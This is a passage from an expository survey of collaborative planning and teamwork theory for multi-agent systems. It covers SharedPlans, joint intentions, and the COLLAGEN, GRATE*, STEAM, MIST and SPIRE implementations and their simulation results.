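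6. He puts up a diagram of the network and suggests node41. "The node with the lightest traffic" might have described the same machine, but it would have been no use unless she could tell which machine that was. She agrees, and this plan comes off the stack too.

She then asks him to divert the traffic, and he agrees. In SharedPlan terms, this exchange assigns a subaction to one member, who now intends to do it.

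Both partners in that example lacked a recipe, but *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* (Lochbaum, 1995) analyses a conversation in which only one does. An expert is telling an apprentice how to take the pump off an air compressor, and says he must first remove the flywheel. He asks how. She tells him to loosen two screws and pull it off, but he can find only one screw and asks where the other is. His first question is about a missing recipe, and his second is about an object he can't identify. The expert can explain both questions by what the apprentice still needs to know to do his part.

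### Guessing the recipe

The hearer may not know which recipe the speaker has in mind. Lochbaum's algorithm guesses, and stores its guess as a tree of recipes covering all the actions discussed so far. When the speaker mentions another action, the algorithm looks for a place for it in the tree and checks that all the constraints can still be satisfied together. If they can't, it goes back and tries a different recipe.

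In one example, a user is editing a network of concepts on a screen. She asks the system to show the concept "employee", and then complains that she can't fit a new one below it. Suppose the system has guessed that she wants to delete something. No step in the recipe for deleting involves fitting anything in, so the algorithm switches to the recipe for adding data, which requires free space on the screen. The system can now treat the complaint as the start of a plan to make space. It should also avoid clearing the screen, since the user needs to see the employee concept to do what she wants.

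If no recipe works, the implemented program prints the one it tried and why it failed. Lochbaum regards this as a starting point for negotiation, but she left negotiation to future research. Her rule for recognising a new segment also requires speakers to name at the outset the action or state of affairs they want, and people are often less direct.

### The weird creature

Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, modelled a small negotiation of this kind, in which two people try to agree on which object one of them means. One says, "See the weird creature." The other asks whether it is the one in the corner, and the first says it is the one on the television. Their program plays the second speaker, who believes that two objects in the room are weird, a fern in the corner and an antenna on the television.

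The program treats the description as a plan for getting the hearer to identify an object. "The weird creature" fits both the fern and the antenna, so the plan has an error. The program picks the fern arbitrarily and extends the description with "in the corner". Its partner rejects the extension and replaces it with "on the television". Only the antenna fits the new description, so the program accepts it.

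Heeman and Hirst had two objections to the early SharedPlans work by Grosz, Sidner and Lochbaum. The first is that partners need an intention towards the goal itself, as well as beliefs and intentions about the actions in the plan. Without it, when the first description fails and the agreed actions become useless, they have no clear reason to keep looking for a better description.

The 1996 theory largely resolves this. It requires each member of a group to intend that the group do the whole action, even while the plan is partial. Lochbaum's 1995 summary of the requirements, based on the 1993 theory, has no such clause, but her 1998 summary lists it first. Heeman and Hirst also wanted this intention, together with the current plan, to lead agents to adopt beliefs and intentions about further actions. In the 1996 theory, the axioms for helping and the requirement to complete a partial plan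 produce much of this effect. However, Heeman and Hirst appeal to Searle's we-intention, whereas Grosz and Kraus use only the intentions of individuals.

Their second objection is that even a partial SharedPlan can contain only actions that both agents believe will contribute to the goal. But people often propose steps that their partner doesn't believe will help, or that they themselves are unsure about. In Heeman and Hirst's model, a proposal replaces the current plan as soon as the partner understands it, whether or not it will work. The partners then judge the plan and stop when both find it adequate.

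The 1996 theory doesn't really meet this objection. It allows gaps in a recipe, but the members must still mutually believe in the steps they have included. Lochbaum's algorithm fails when the hearer disagrees with a step. Heeman and Hirst's approach seems better for the middle of a discussion, when the partners need to keep track of a suggestion that one of them thinks is wrong. But it would be a dangerous way to describe what they have agreed to do, because an agent might begin a step that its partner had understood but not accepted.

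### Accepting without believing

When Lochbaum's agent speaks, it assumes that what it said has become mutually believed unless its partner disagrees. This default acceptance keeps conversations short, but silence can also mean that the partner was busy or didn't hear. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* lists default acceptance among common assumptions that do not always hold for autonomous agents with limited resources.

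Even an explicit "Ok" may not show what someone believes. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (Saget and Guyomard, 2006) gives an example. Tom and Laura once had lunch at Chez Dominique. While Laura was away, the restaurant changed its name to Restaurant la Petite Maison. She now suggests meeting at Chez Dominique. Tom knows about the new name but says "Ok" because he knows which place she means. If his acceptance made it mutually believed that the restaurant is called Chez Dominique, he would have to believe something he knows to be false.

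Saget and Guyomard therefore propose a weaker attitude, *collective acceptance*, which arises when one partner proposes something and the other accepts it for the purpose at hand. Neither has to believe it. The old name is good enough for meeting at the restaurant, but an old address would not work if Tom wanted to post Laura a letter.

This is convincing for descriptions, which only have to pick out the right object, but it doesn't work for recipes. If Kate expects Dan's recipe to fail but accepts it to avoid an argument, they don't have a SharedPlan. Dan may not discover this until she declines to buy the ingredients.

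### COLLAGEN: a travel agent on the screen

*COLLAGEN* (Rich and Sidner, 1998) implements the SharedPlan theory of discourse in software for interface agents, which are programs that help someone use another program. It is a collaboration manager, which tracks what the user and the agent are trying to do together. It isn't tied to one application, and Rich and Sidner used it to build an agent for a simple air-travel program. Both the user and the agent can take the initiative, and the agent doesn't need to understand natural language.

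The developer first writes a library of recipes for the tasks people will do with the application. For air travel, a recipe for planning a trip might include choosing the cities, setting the dates and finding flights. COLLAGEN uses this library to connect the user's and the agent's actions to their goals, and builds up a history of the interaction.

COLLAGEN's history groups clicks and messages by the goals they serve, with segments for smaller goals inside those for larger ones, whereas an ordinary log would list them in order of time. If a user changed the departure date three times while looking for a cheap flight to Denver, all three changes would belong to the segment for finding that flight, which would lie within the segment for the whole trip. This structure lets the user return to an earlier goal without remembering which clicks belonged to it.

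Lochbaum had sketched how an agent might choose what to say next. The agent lists the beliefs and intentions still missing from the partial plan, picks one, decides how to establish it and speaks accordingly. She didn't specify how the agent should pick. COLLAGEN doesn't either. It provides candidates for the next contribution, and the agent built on top of it chooses among them. A developer can therefore use the same recipes to make an agent that mostly waits for the user or one that often takes the lead.

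Tambe observed that COLLAGEN does not reason explicitly from intending-that. In the full theory, Kate keeps the pan free because she intends that Dan be able to make his lasagna. An agent without this reasoning can offer the next step in a recipe, but it has no general reason to avoid getting in its partner's way. This may matter little when one agent helps one user plan a trip, since the recipes contain most of the useful help, but it would matter more if several agents were competing for the same seats.

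### Messages as instructions to a program

Languages for programming BDI agents take a more direct approach to communication. AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996, is a simplified language based on the Procedural Reasoning System. An AgentSpeak agent has beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the context in which it applies and a series of things to do. These plans are closer to what Grosz and Kraus call recipes.

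*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) specifies what happens inside an AgentSpeak agent when a message arrives. Every message has an explicit type, and some types match the kinds of addition in Lochbaum's model. *Tell* adds a belief, which the receiver labels with the sender's name. *TellHow* adds a plan to the receiver's library. *Achieve* gives the receiver a goal, and the receiver's own plans determine whether it pursues the goal, refuses or does nothing.

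In one example, a robot in a helicopter sees fire spreading south through a building and sends a *tell* message to the commander robot. The message triggers a plan in which the commander sends the nearest firefighting robot an *achieve* message, giving it the goal of taking up a post on the south side.

Earlier standards for agent messages defined their meaning through the mental states of sender and receiver, but nobody can check whether an arbitrary program "believes" what it sends. An AgentSpeak agent stores its beliefs explicitly, so a programmer can inspect them.

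A function written by the programmer determines whether the sender is entitled to send that type of message with that content. The receiver does not compare the message with a shared plan. If the sender is entitled, the receiver processes the message; otherwise it discards the message without replying. A sender that gets no reply therefore can't assume that the receiver has agreed, or even that it has taken any notice.

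Programmers can combine these messages into richer exchanges. Vieira and colleagues show how two agents might come to share a belief *P*, meaning that each believes *P* and believes that the other does. Both agents have the same three plans for establishing this shared belief.

| When the plan applies | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| It does not yet hold *P* as its own belief | It adds *P* to its beliefs and pursues the goal again |
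| It holds *P* but has no record that its partner does | It tells the partner *P* and asks the partner to pursue the same goal |
| It holds *P* and has a record that its partner does | Nothing more |

As printed, these plans seem to stop one message too early. Suppose the helicopter robot wants to share the belief that the fire is spreading south. It tells the commander this and asks the commander to pursue the shared belief. When the commander receives the first message, it records that the helicopter robot holds the belief and then adopts the belief itself. The third plan now applies, so the commander stops without telling the helicopter robot anything. Vieira and colleagues' proof that the agents will eventually share the belief assumes that the commander goes through the same steps as the helicopter robot, including the *tell*. One easy fix is to have the third plan send a *tell* before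 it finishes.

A more basic difference is that the commander adopts the belief because the other robot asked it to, whereas the hearer in Lochbaum's model first checks whether he agrees. An AgentSpeak programmer who wanted such a check would have to write it into the plans.

Vieira and colleagues assume a reliable network for this exchange, and their proof also requires that no other plan delete the belief before the agents share it. Even then, the agents reach only the first two levels of mutual belief. Vieira and colleagues leave mutual belief out of the language itself because agents can't reach it when messages may be lost, but programmers can use acknowledgements to add as many levels as they want.

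They also provide plans for delegating a task. The requesting agent records that it has asked and sends an *achieve* message. If the receiver can take on the task, it reports that it has agreed, does the work and then reports that it has finished. If it can't, it says so immediately. If the need comes up again after the receiver has agreed but before it has reported finishing, the requester sends a message saying that the task should be done by now.

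With these reports, the requester knows at the start whether it can count on the other agent. But the printed plans contain no message for the receiver to send if it agrees and later gives up. Under a joint persistent goal, the receiver would have to report giving up. Here the requester finds out only if the programmer has added another plan or if the receiver answers the requester's reminder.

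## Electricity control and helicopter teams: joint intentions in working systems

Nick Jennings built GRATE, a framework for making separate expert systems work together. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes its use in managing an electricity network, in a scenario based on a real installation in northern Spain. The agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened. Much of the trouble came from agents that abandoned a task without telling the others. Some agents kept working towards a goal that another agent already knew was obsolete. Others dropped a request because a more important job had come up, and the agents that had made the request went on waiting for results.

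Jennings concluded that the agents knew too little about how to work in a team. He built an extended system, GRATE*, whose agents follow explicit rules based on the theory of joint intentions.

### Committing to a goal and to a recipe

The electricity team has three agents. A monitoring agent receives messages from the network, decides whether they indicate a fault, and if so alerts the other two. A blackout agent then works out which part of the network has lost power, while a diagnosis agent makes a quick guess at which components are faulty. The diagnosis agent then runs a slower, more accurate analysis and checks it against the blackout area, which should contain the faulty components. Meanwhile, the monitoring agent keeps watching the network. If the fault clears by itself, the other two may have no way of noticing and so will keep diagnosing it.

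Jennings's joint responsibility model includes the joint persistent goal of Levesque and colleagues, which members may drop only if they make it mutually believed that the goal has ended, and adds a separate commitment to the recipe. As Jennings and Mamdani point out in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (1999, first published in 1992), a team that gives up its plan usually needs a new plan for the same goal. The two commitments therefore end for different reasons and require different responses.

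| What an agent learns | Which commitment ends | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The alarms did not come from a real fault | Goal | Abandons the diagnosis |
| Another agent has already found the faulty components | Goal | Stops, since the work is done |
| Further faults have changed the network so much that the agents' models are wrong | Recipe | Draws up a new solution |
| The blackout agent was busy with something else and missed its time | Recipe | Reschedules the remaining work |

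In each case, the agent that notices the problem stops its own part of the work and looks for a remedy. It must then tell all its teammates that it is no longer committed, explain why, and suggest what to do instead.

In GRATE*, the agent that first detects the need for joint action becomes the leader and divides up the work. It asks the agents it considers capable whether they will take part, then picks as few as possible to save messages and reduce the chance that one drops out. It goes through the actions in order and agrees on a time for each.

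Suppose the diagnosis agent is the leader and asks the blackout agent to start a task at time 19, when the blackout agent already has another task. If the new task has the higher priority, the blackout agent accepts it and reschedules the other one. If not, it finds the next free time, say 22, reserves it and reports it to the leader, which delays the later actions by three. This is a simple procedure for intention reconciliation, which Grosz and Kraus left to designers.

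The way GRATE* sets priorities is less convincing. In the thesis, fault diagnosis has a basic value of 10 and gets another 10 for being a joint action. The agents then divide this total equally among its four tasks, so finding the blackout area has a priority of only 5. In Jennings's example, a local job gets a bonus of 5, so even one with the lowest basic value, 1, would come first. Since the recipe needs all four tasks, it makes little sense for each task's priority to fall as the number of tasks grows. In Jennings and Mamdani's example, the same task keeps the full priority of 20.

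### The price of leaving quietly

Jennings and Mamdani compared three ways of organising the electricity agents.

- **Responsible agents** formed teams, agreed on recipes and told each other when a commitment ended.
- **Selfish agents** formed teams in the same way, but an agent that realised the joint action was doomed simply stopped, without telling the others.
- **Implicit groups** had only individual intentions. They formed no explicit teams, but passed on information that they believed would interest other agents.

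In each series of runs, the experimenters set the probability that the joint action would become unsustainable. All the reasons for this were equally likely, and the problem was equally likely to arise at any point during the action. They measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between when the problem arose and when an agent stopped working on the action, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs.

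The responsible agents wasted significantly less effort than either of the other groups. The selfish agents did worst, because those that couldn't detect the problem themselves finished all their pointless work. Jennings reports in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* that the difference was most noticeable when joint actions were most likely to fail.

Responsible agents always took longer to start than implicit groups, since they had to form a team and agree on a solution each time. Jennings and Mamdani also expected a shortage of processing power to affect responsible agents more, but limiting how many coordination rules an agent could apply per cycle hardly changed the difference in starting times until the limit was very low. Slow messages were a bigger problem, because the responsible agents' starting and finishing times rose more sharply than the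 implicit groups' as the delay per message grew. Jennings and Mamdani suggest that urgent or simple jobs may need a protocol with less overhead.

The comparison with the selfish agents comes close to isolating the effect of the duty to report, but it is an easy test for the agents that report. An agent told that its work is pointless will naturally stop sooner than one that isn't, and the measure of wasted effort leaves out the effort of sending messages. The selfish agents also lacked the informal messages that helped the implicit groups. A more interesting comparison would have been with an agent that reports only when it has a reason to, as in SharedPlans. It might have saved nearly as much effort with fewer messages.

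### The commander who flew home alone

Tambe found similar failures in larger teams. His agents piloted helicopters in a commercial simulator for military training, on virtual battlefields that could hold hundreds of other agents. In the domain he calls Attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point, where most of them wait while one or two scouts inspect the position from which the company will attack and report back. Each pilot was a separate copy of Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents. The programmers had added the coordination by hand, for example by giving a scout a plan for telling the others when it had finished.

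This worked for two or three pilots. As the teams grew and human pilots specified more complex missions, it began to break down. Tambe lists examples from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996:

- After breaking off an engagement, the commander flew home alone and left its company at the battle position.
- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
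- On another mission only a scout reached the holding point. It scouted the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off while they were still at base.
- The orders failed to assign anyone to scout, so the whole company stopped at the holding point and stayed there.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, and the company planned an unnecessary detour.

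The programmers first dealt with such failures by adding more special-purpose plans, but they found out which plans were missing only when a mission went wrong. The underlying problem was that each pilot's program represented only that pilot's own activities. When scouts flew ahead to inspect the battle position and the others waited, no single pilot performed the whole activity, so no program explicitly recorded it or who was taking part. A pilot therefore could not work out what a crash meant for the team.

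### Plans that belong to a team

Tambe's solution was STEAM, a set of general rules for teamwork that he added to Soar. Its basic unit is the *team operator*, a plan that a team or subteam carries out together. Like an ordinary Soar operator, it has rules for selecting, applying and ending it. The agents determine at run time whether an individual, a subteam or the whole team is executing an operator. Operators nest inside one another. For example, the company's joint intention to execute the mission includes a joint intention to engage the enemy, within which each pilot individually intends to use its own weapons.

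Every pilot keeps a private record of its beliefs and a copy of the *team state*, which represents what the team mutually believes. The pilots share no memory, so their copies could become inconsistent. To prevent this, STEAM allows a pilot to change its copy only through a team operator.

Before starting a team operator, the pilots normally go through a request-and-confirm protocol:

1. The leader broadcasts a request and commits itself to the operator. If the team hasn't formed a joint intention within a time limit, the leader broadcasts the request again.
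2. The other pilots wait for the request. Each then broadcasts in turn that it is committed too.
3. When all have confirmed, they have a joint intention and can begin.

Even before the last confirmation arrives, a committed pilot must tell the others if it learns that the action is finished, impossible or irrelevant. With this protocol, a pilot no longer leaves for the battle while its teammates are still reading their orders. In the underlying theory, any agent can prevent a joint intention by refusing, but STEAM pilots go along with the leader even if they initially disagree, because Tambe left negotiation for future work.

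To end a team operator, a pilot has to update the team state. Suppose one pilot sees enemy tanks on the way home. The tanks make the current flight plan unachievable, and the pilot's copy of the team state doesn't yet include this. The pilot therefore broadcasts a message that ends the flight plan for everyone and gives the tanks' position and direction. The commander who flew home alone would also have had to tell its company that the engagement was over. If only a subteam is executing the operator, the message goes only to that subteam.

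The duty to report and the request-and-confirm protocol both come from joint intentions. But a single joint intention to complete the mission wouldn't prevent pilots from pursuing it in ways that cancel each other out. STEAM therefore requires the team to agree on each common step as well. This produces a structure much like a partial SharedPlan, which the company fills in as it flies. As in SharedPlans, teammates don't need to know the details of each other's recipes, but those at the holding point must be able to tell whether the scouts still intend to scout.

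STEAM doesn't reason explicitly from intending-that. The pilot includes the tanks' position because a programmer has declared that evading the tanks requires it. The programmer therefore has to foresee who will need which information.

### Replacing a lost teammate

In STEAM, the programmer must also specify how each member's work contributes to a team operator. Tambe calls a member's or subteam's part a *role*, and the programmer can combine roles in three ways.

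- **AND:** the operator succeeds only if every role does, OP ⇔ op₁ ∧ … ∧ opₙ.
- **OR:** one successful role is enough, OP ⇔ op₁ ∨ … ∨ opₙ.
- **Dependency:** one member can perform its role only if another performs its own, opᵢ ⇒ opⱼ.

The programmer can also mix these. If an operator needs (op₁ ∨ op₂) ∧ op₃, the team can lose the first or the second member and carry on, but it can't continue without the third.

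Waiting while scouts inspect the battle position is an AND-combination of two roles, scouting and waiting, so when the only scout crashes, the others can infer that the operator has become unachievable. Engaging the enemy is an OR-combination, so the company can continue as long as one pilot has ammunition. In one of the early exercises, every pilot ran out of ammunition and the company didn't realise that its mission was over. When the roles are explicit, the pilots can infer this from one another's reports. Flying in formation combines an OR with dependencies, since every pilot depends on the lead helicopter.

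When a team operator fails because of its roles, the pilots form a joint intention to repair it. If the problem is a single missing role that the team can't do without, they proceed as follows:

1. Each pilot looks for individuals or subteams, possibly including itself, with the abilities the role needs.
2. It rules out any candidate that the team can't spare from its current work.
3. One of the remaining candidates takes the role, and the whole team hears about the change. A subteam's leader can volunteer the subteam.
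4. The new holder drops any less important commitments that conflict with the role.

This lets a subteam take over the scouting if the orders have assigned nobody to it. Tambe found that no repair was possible in two cases, when the company lost its only scout and when the scout lost its company, but the survivors did conclude that the mission had failed and went home. This decision is also a team operator, so nobody leaves without telling whoever remains.

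The procedure works only if agents notice when a teammate has stopped performing a role. This is easy when a helicopter crashes in view of the others, but in simulated football a player may have to infer from a teammate's movements whether that teammate is running to receive a pass.

### When a message is worth sending

If the pilots announced the beginning and end of every team operator, they would have to send many messages, which takes time and can be dangerous in hostile territory. STEAM therefore compares the drawbacks of sending a message with the expected harm of staying silent.

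Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends a team operator. Let *B* be the benefit to the team of ending it, *C*c the cost of a message, and *C*mt the cost of miscoordination if some teammates don't know the fact. Let τ be the probability that the fact is not already common knowledge. The expected values are then:

- **If the pilot sends the message:** *B* − *C*c, assuming that the message arrives.
- **If it stays silent:** (1 − τ)*B* + τ(*B* − *C*mt) = *B* − τ*C*mt.

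Sending is better when *B* − *C*c > *B* − τ*C*mt, which simplifies to

τ*C*mt > *C*c.

The benefit *B* cancels out because the team ends the operator in either case, so only the likelihood and severity of a misunderstanding matter.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. STEAM itself used only the values low, medium and high.

| Situation | τ | *C*mt | τ*C*mt | *C*c | Decision |
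|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reaches a waypoint in clear weather | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| It reaches the waypoint in fog | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | Send |
| A pilot sees a tank in clear weather | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Send |
| The company reaches the waypoint in fog, and the enemy may overhear | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 20 | Stay silent |

In clear weather the other pilots can probably see the waypoint, and little harm follows if one doesn't see it. They can probably see the tank too, but a pilot that doesn't see it may fly straight over it. STEAM estimates τ by assuming that pilots in the same place can see the same things. The costs come from the programmers' knowledge of the domain.

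Agents use the same rule to decide when to skip the request-and-confirm protocol. If γ is the probability that the team isn't yet jointly committed and *C*me is the cost of starting without that commitment, the pilots use the protocol only when γ*C*me > *C*c. They take γ to be low if, for example, they have just finished a team operator together and have only one possible next step. A pilot that gets this wrong may start too early, but it stops and goes through the protocol when its teammates' messages arrive.

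Sometimes a pilot isn't sure that what it has seen should end the team's action. A distant tank may be no threat. If δ is the probability that it is one, and *C*n is the nuisance of calling off the action for nothing, the pilot announces the end only when

δτ*C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ)*C*n.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that δ = 0.3, τ*C*mt = 10, *C*c = 2 and *C*n = 5. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 5.5, so the pilot should not call off the flight. For such cases, STEAM has a milder message that reports a threat without ending the action. This message helps less if the danger is real, but it has no nuisance cost.

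Tambe argues that agents can choose when to speak without violating the theory of joint intentions, because the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief, not a message. This is reasonable for the waypoint in clear weather, where the pilots can reach mutual belief by looking. It is harder to accept for the last row of the table, where the pilot thinks its teammates probably don't know and still says nothing. STEAM lets an agent weigh its duty to report against other considerations, which brings STEAM's approach closer to SharedPlans.

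The rule also does not account for lost messages. If only a fraction *r* of messages get through, the pilot should send one only when *r*τ*C*mt > *C*c, since a lost message has no benefit. In STEAM the leader repeats an unanswered request, but Tambe leaves the problem of reaching mutual belief over an unreliable channel to future work.

### What the helicopter and football teams showed

Besides Attack, Tambe used STEAM in Transport, where escort helicopters protect others carrying simulated troops, and in RoboCup simulated football. The figures for each domain show roughly how much of the teamwork code he could reuse.

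| | Attack | Transport | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest team | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Total rules per agent | 1,575 | 1,333 | 454 |
| STEAM rules used | 283 | 283 | 110 |
| Reuse of STEAM rules | First use | 100% | 38% |
| Team operators | 17 | 14 | 11 |

Transport needed no new rules for coordination or communication. This saved a lot of work, but Transport and Attack both involved military helicopters in the same simulator, so the 100 percent reuse is weaker evidence of generality than it might seem. RoboCup was a more demanding test. The players were too poor at spatial reasoning and at tracking each other's movements to use many of the rules for role monitoring and repair. Tambe thought reuse might rise as these abilities improved.

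The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert human pilots evaluated them favourably. STEAM addressed all the recorded failures that had prompted it, and in benchmark runs it avoided almost all the earlier system's teamwork failures. It was also easier to change. When the experts asked for the company to avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres, but coordinating the pilots took only one new condition for ending the flight plan. Tambe estimates that without STEAM, programmers would have had to write at least 51 communication operators for Attack to announce commitments and their end, three for each of the 17 team operators. That count excludes anything needed to let the pilots choose when to communicate.

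To test the communication rule, he compared three versions of the team. The *balanced* team used the full rule, the *cautious* team always communicated, and the *reckless* team communicated only when miscoordination would do serious harm. In one experiment, four-helicopter Attack teams flew under six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for communicating.

The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The balanced team reported waypoints when visibility was poor and sent fewer messages when the penalty for communicating rose. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody passed on information that the others probably lacked but whose absence would do only moderate harm. When Tambe let all the pilots hear radio messages meant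 for the commander, the reckless team reached the battle position but got stuck there. It sent more messages than before because it completed more of the mission.

A second experiment increased the size of the teams, with each team running on a single workstation. The cautious team could not run in real time with more than six agents in Attack or more than seven in Transport. These limits depend on the computer, but they show how quickly constant reporting uses up the agents' time.

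In one Transport scenario, the reckless team completed the mission with only one or two messages. The balanced team sent more than it needed to, which Tambe takes as a sign that his rule could be improved. When he changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team still performed properly but the reckless team didn't. A designer who tested only the first scenario might have removed the extra messages without seeing that they could help when the helicopters were late.

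Simulations like these are good for showing that a mechanism can prevent a particular failure, because an experimenter can repeat a mission and change only the visibility or the cost of a message. They are weaker evidence that STEAM's rule is the best one. It is easy to send fewer messages than the cautious team, and Tambe didn't compare the balanced team with a carefully hand-coded one. The programmers also supplied the costs that the agents used in their decisions. In a real operation nobody may know how much damage a missed message would do, and an agent that greatly underestimates the damage will behave like a member of the reckless team.

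### Programming SharedPlans directly

Tambe built mainly on joint intentions and borrowed from SharedPlans. Nguyen and Wobcke started from SharedPlans instead in *A Flexible Framework for SharedPlans* (2006). They complained that existing implementations served particular applications, such as electronic commerce or distance learning, while general platforms for teamwork had too little theory behind them. Their framework, MIST, runs on JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents.

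A programmer using MIST writes recipes that list the subactions, specify which ones the same agent must perform, and give conditions for starting each action and for counting the whole as a success. In one example, the goal of three scouting helicopters and an infantry platoon is to get most of the soldiers to a battlefield. The soldiers can move five time units after they finish building a bridge, as long as one of two scouting plans has succeeded. The first plan starts after sunrise once there is fuel, and the second starts only if the first fails.

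When an agent receives a request for a group action, it lists the groups that might be able to perform it and picks one of them, and a leader, at random. The agents then form their plan in stages:

1. Every member of the chosen group must agree to take part.
2. The leader asks for recipes, selects one and asks everyone to commit to it.
3. The members say which roles they are prepared to fill. The leader assigns the roles, and each member confirms only if it believes that the whole assignment is feasible.

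The attempt fails if the members can't agree at any one stage. Once they begin acting, each agent reports whether its action succeeded only to the agents whose actions depend on it. STEAM broadcasts to the team or subteam when a message seems worth the overhead, whereas MIST uses the recipe to determine who needs to know.

Nguyen and Wobcke then check the result against the definition of a partial SharedPlan. They obtain the required mutual beliefs by assuming that agents are truthful and that every message arrives within a known time, which avoids the two generals' problem. An observer can attribute most of these beliefs to an agent because the agent has started the processes for carrying out its part, even though it doesn't store them separately. If the recipe is incomplete, the agents assume that they will be able to complete it, since working out whether they can would require predicting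 the future. This belief is rather uninformed, but it satisfies the definition, which requires only a belief.

They also found the theory unclear about what happens after the agents begin. A cook who has chopped the onions presumably no longer intends to chop them, so the cooks may still have their original SharedPlan or only a plan for the remaining steps. The definitions describe a group at the moment it forms a plan, so a programmer has to decide which.

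The biggest omission concerns intending-that. Nguyen and Wobcke take it to mean that each member intends the assigned agent or group to do its action, and they represent this through the messages that synchronise the work or call it off. They do not try to satisfy Grosz and Kraus's axioms about rational agents, including the one against conflicting intentions, because they think the complex reasoning required would at best make the system inefficient and might be impossible to compute. MIST agents therefore don't check for conflicts between different team plans, so an agent could promise to help two teams at the same time and discover the problem only when both were waiting for it.

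## Outside offers and costly help: simulated tests of commitment

An agent that has promised to help two teams at the same time has to let one down. Grosz and Kraus (1996) require the agent to reconcile its intentions, but they leave designers to decide which intention it should keep and how much help to a partner is worth. Grosz, Kraus and several co-workers later tried to answer both questions by calculating expected utility, and they tested this approach in simulations.

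*Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a student on a university's systems administration team. He has agreed to upgrade an operating system, but a friend offers him a ticket to a Nobel Prize winner's lecture scheduled for the same time. If the computer were his own, he would only have to consider his schedule, but as a team member he must also consider how his colleagues will react if he goes to the lecture.

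### A week in SPIRE

Sullivan and colleagues built SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments) to study such choices. In the 1999 version, twelve agents repeat the same group activity every week for 52 weeks. The activity consists of 400 tasks, each worth between 5 and 100 to the agent that does it.

1. A central scheduler gives each agent ten tasks in order of rank, so the agent with the best record gets the ten most valuable. It assigns the rest at random.
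2. Agents picked at random receive a total of 250 to 350 outside offers, each of which clashes with a task the agent already has. The offers are worth between 100 and 195, so even the worst is worth as much as the best task.
3. An agent that accepts an offer *defaults* on its task. If another agent is free, it does the task and earns its value. Otherwise the task goes undone.
4. Each default costs the group about 109, plus four times the task's value if nobody takes over. The twelve agents share this cost equally.
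5. At the end of the week, an agent's score falls by one for every default with a replacement and by five for every default without. Only half of the previous week's score carries over, so old defaults gradually matter less.

Suppose an agent has a task worth 50 and gets an offer worth 145. If it defaults and no other agent can replace it, the group loses 109 + 200 = 309, and the agent's share of that loss is about 26. The agent would earn 145 − 26 = 119 now instead of 50, a gain of 69.

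The agent weighs this against the income it will lose by falling in the ranking. It estimates next week's loss, *L*, and applies a discount factor δ for each week ahead, giving a total of δ*L* + δ²*L* + … . With δ = 0.8 and many weeks left, the total is about 4*L*, so the agent keeps its commitment only if it expects to lose more than about 17 a week.

When rank had no effect on the tasks agents received, they accepted over 90 percent of the outside offers. After costs, the group's income from its tasks was about −2.7, where 1 is what it would have earned without any defaults. Even with their earnings from these offers, the agents lost money on average. Each had considered its share of the cost of its own defaults, but not what it would pay when other agents defaulted.

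When ten or more of each agent's weekly tasks depended on rank, defaults fell sharply. Agents then earned slightly more than if they had all done their assigned tasks.

The payoffs explain much of this result. If a replacement is available, a default raises the agents' combined income whenever the offer is worth more than 109, as most are. Without a replacement, the group also loses the task and pays four times its value, so even the best offer makes up for the default only if the task is worth 15 or less. Agents will therefore do well under any penalty that prevents most defaults when no replacement is available but still allows many when one is. If the outside offers had been worth less than the tasks, the best policy would have been never to default.

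The simulations are more informative about how a penalty can fail. Sullivan and colleagues expected fewer defaults when they scheduled more tasks at the same time, because replacements would be harder to find. Instead, the default rate rose until every agent was busy in every time slot. There were now enough valuable tasks that low-ranked agents got nearly as good a selection as high-ranked agents, so a bad record hurt them less. When Sullivan and colleagues later kept the share of tasks assigned by rank constant, the default rate fell as they had expected. A team could therefore weaken its own penalty by taking on more work.

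### An agent's opinion of itself

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, gave the agents a sort of conscience. Each agent keeps a private store of "brownie points", which measure how responsible it considers itself to be. No other agent sees them, and they do not affect which tasks the agent gets. If the task is worth *b* and the offer is worth *g*, the agent

- loses *b*²/*g* points if it defaults;
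- gains *g*/*b* points if it turns the offer down.

With a task worth 50 and an offer worth 145, the agent would lose about 17 points by leaving or gain about 3 by staying. It loses more points if the abandoned task is important, and fewer if the offer is very good.

To compare points with money, the agent divides its expected income from each option by the larger of the two incomes, and does the same with the points. Suppose, with invented totals, that it starts with 100 points and expects an income of 1,000 if it defaults and 950 if it stays. Defaulting then scores 1 for income and 0.80 for points, while staying scores 0.95 and 1. If the agent weights points by *w* and income by 1 − *w*, it will stay when *w* is above about 0.2.

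As Glass and Grosz increased this weight, the agents defaulted less and the group earned more from its tasks. Total income, including outside offers, was highest at a weight of 0.3, though neighbouring values did about as well. More conscientious agents turned down offers worth more than the group would have lost.

This finding applied only to the busiest schedule tested. With fewer tasks, total income was roughly the same across a wide range of weights, and seemed highest when agents gave their points no weight at all. A designer who wants the group's own work done would still have reason to make agents give their points some weight, but not as a way to raise their income.

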